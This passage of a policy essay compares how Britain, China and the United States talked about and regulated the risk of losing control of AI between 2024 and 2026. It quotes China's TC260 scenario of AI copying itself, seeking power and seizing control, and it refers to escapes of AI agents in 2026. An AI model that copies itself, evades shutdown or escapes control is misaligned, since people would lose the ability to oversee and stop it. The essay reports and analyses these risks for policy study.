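The compact is also a year away. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suggests that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency in planning AI experiments doubled every three months. Even if the timetable holds, a capability growing at that rate would increase 16-fold before the summit.

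Burnham has questioned more openly than any previous prime minister whether AI can be controlled, but his measures still depend on the assumption that it can. That would change if a compact required governments to halt systems that fail to meet his guardrails.

### China's safety frameworks

Carnegie Endowment (2024) reads Chinese leaders' long-standing calls for "controllable" AI as mainly about state control. It finds the first hint of concern about the safety of advanced systems in policy documents from September 2021, when an official expert committee published ethical norms for AI. The British government published its strategy the same month. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative. He used it to call for safer and more controllable AI, according to CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk by a Chinese government research institute.

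The first explicit scenario came in September 2024, in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", it describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans". This is clearly about people losing control of machines, and the framework covers foreign suppliers separately, in a passage on export restrictions and chip supply.

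The committee placed the scenario last in its list of risks, under ethics. A table at the end of the framework matches each risk with technical countermeasures. For this risk it lists only one, which is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". This doesn't fit the danger, because even an excellent emergency switch for a hospital's diagnostic software would do nothing about a copy running on rented computers abroad.

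Other, more useful parts of the framework advise developers to work on reliable alignment methods and to be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. The framework also advises organisations in key sectors to avoid relying completely on AI for decisions and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A power company with this ability could keep operating after losing confidence in its AI, so the advice prepares for a failure of control. But it is only advice, and the committee's opening principles include "Prioritize the innovative development of AI".

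TC260 issued version 2.0 of its framework on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes a new scenario in which AI might undergo "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" before it begins to compete with people for control. The drafters therefore no longer assumed that the worst harm would develop gradually. They also added a principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in China's approach.

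The countermeasures in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 also became more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters want people to keep the final say through a "human control system" at critical stages. For extreme situations, they suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control". They also sort risks into five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

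A one-click control works only if someone clicks it in time and the system has not already copied itself elsewhere. The drafters proposed this control just after describing a system that might copy itself, so in their own scenario it relies on an assumption they had already questioned. The control is still worth having because it could stop many less capable or less evasive systems.

Neither version is law. The announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes it as a "technical document". Such texts can lead to rules fairly quickly in China. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by the time version 2.0 appeared. Sheehan and Singer point out that control over politically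 sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. Work on loss of control has moved more slowly. One week after version 2.0, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that these do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced systems.

Chinese experts do not all treat loss of control as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but made it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), "loss of control" had no established Chinese definition for AI. Officials would need a definition before they could enforce a rule against loss of control.

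In July 2026 Xi himself voiced the concern, saying at an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", as The Straits Times reports. He also asked officials to watch for "intrinsic and derivative risks". TC260 had introduced a "derivative" category in version 2.0, which suggests that his speechwriters drew on the experts' work. In August a Foreign Ministry official said that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. TC260 released version 3.0 in September, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) discusses it as a preview of Xi's meeting with President Trump.

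Meanwhile, the Chinese government kept promoting AI as vigorously as before. In August 2025, a month before version 2.0, the State Council issued its "AI+" policy to spread AI throughout society. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a later report on AI safety, presents the policy as a cycle in which innovation and use drive each other. Sheehan and Singer judged that autumn that China still weighed opportunities more heavily than risks "in both rhetoric and practice". Xi's statement has since changed the rhetoric. Like Burnham, he demanded that people keep control, without settling what officials should do about a system that nobody knows how to keep under control.

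### President Trump's statements

In the United States, the administration admitted in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 that developers poorly understand their most advanced systems. On 14 September 2026, however, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In a post that month, quoted by ABC News, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

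A person could dismiss human extinction as a "hoax" and still expect less extreme but still serious failures of control. The claim in the post is broader, but it is about state control, which does not guarantee that developers control their models.

Policy then changed faster than the president's language. On 29 September he signed the voluntary White House accord with AI companies. Five days later he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, which suggests the White House sees AI risk largely as a security matter. In December the task force set the deadlines for carrying out the accord.

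In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

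These later statements can mostly be reconciled. Trump signed a voluntary accord with outside auditors, which is consistent with wanting some precautions, refusing binding ones and not risking the lead over China. The September post fits less well, because auditors would be unnecessary if having the right president were enough.

Unlike Xi and Burnham, Trump has not adopted the principle that people must always keep control. He first dismissed the danger and now accepts that it needs managing, which still assumes that it can be managed. The US spends little on checking that assumption. Its counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, ABC News reports, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

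### Declarations, rules and money

| | Position on control at the end of 2026 | Rules that followed | Support for AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | People must always retain control | None yet that bind developers; proposed G20 compact | At least 20 times more public computing power for AI research by 2030 |
| China | AI should always remain under human control | Non-binding frameworks and guidelines; legislation under study | "AI+" policy to spread AI throughout society |
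| United States | Risks need managing, without robust regulation | Voluntary accord, with deadlines from the task force | Winning the race with China remains a national priority |

No government in the table has scaled back its ambitions for AI because it doubts that people can control the results. That doesn't prove the declarations insincere, since in early December Burnham's was less than a week old and Xi's less than five months old. A government could also believe that loss of control is a serious possibility and still want more hospitals to use today's AI, because it fears different systems.

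Spending on computing power for training advanced models is a better test, because it supports the systems officials say they worry about. A government that took its own principle literally would attach a condition to that spending, such as requiring anyone who trains a large model on public computers to first show how they would stop and correct it. Burnham's announcement contains no such condition.

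### What prompted the changes

New evidence probably explains some of what officials have said. TC260's drafters attributed version 2.0 to technical breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including models that reason much better. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that less than two months before version 2.0, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, publicly warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. In Britain, Sunak acted after hearing from the company heads, and Burnham after speaking to two of them and reading the institute's letter. In each case the evidence was mainly about AI's growing capabilities, and much less about actual failures of control.

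The heads of the leading AI companies helped to alarm Sunak, whatever their motives. This also counts against the idea that governments simply accept the companies' reassurances.

New evidence can't fully explain why positions changed. Kyle wrote in February 2025 that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, yet at that time the British government was putting opportunity and growth first and placing less emphasis on safety.

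Incidents only partly explain these changes. The Chinese scenario dates from 2024, so the escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 cannot have inspired it. Even after the escapes, in September, Trump called the fears a hoax and Burnham talked only about national security. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions may have influenced when Burnham spoke, but it can't explain what he said about machines that build themselves, because it involved people using AI as a weapon.

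Chinese officials published and expanded the loss-of-control scenario while competing with American companies and without any agreed limits on development. This suggests that rivalry is not what kept governments from admitting doubts about control. The officials were still suspicious of their rivals. In September 2026 the minister for state security warned that American models threatened China's infrastructure, and the state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development a "Cold War" tactic.

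Rivalry is better at explaining which measures governments avoid. Trump made his acceptance of guardrails conditional on keeping up with China, and none of the three countries has accepted a binding limit on how capable its models may become. Leaders who fear falling behind seem fairly free to talk about loss of control, but much less free to make large sacrifices to address it. Lock-in would produce the same pattern, since a limit on capability would also threaten the money already spent, so it isn't possible to separate the two explanations using these cases.

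Domestic politics clearly matters in Britain, where the emphasis changed under Sunak, under the Labour government that followed and again under Burnham. But positions can also change under the same leader. Xi's government went from calling for controllable technology to warning that machines might seize control. Trump changed his tone within about two months. Public alarm, pressure from Congress and the coming talks with China could all have contributed, but his statements don't show which did.

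Xi and Burnham may have used similar wording simply because "AI must remain under human control" is easy to agree with and governments often borrow phrases from one another.

Three cases are too few to show which explanation is right, because there are more possible causes than countries and several causes often occurred together. In Britain, the cyberattack, the institute's letter, the calls to company heads and the announcement all happened within about two weeks. The comparison also mixes technical frameworks with speeches and social media posts, which officials write for different readers and with different amounts of care.

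The choice of countries is also a problem. All three have leading AI companies, a well-known testing institute or both, and their leaders have said a great deal about control. Studying only governments that spoke can't show why others stay silent. Adding Canada would help. In June 2026, weeks before the first escape, it launched a strategy with a target for AI adoption, and its officials saw the same news as everyone else that summer. If they have left the target and its conditions unchanged, interviews could establish whether they considered the risk and dismissed it or never discussed it.
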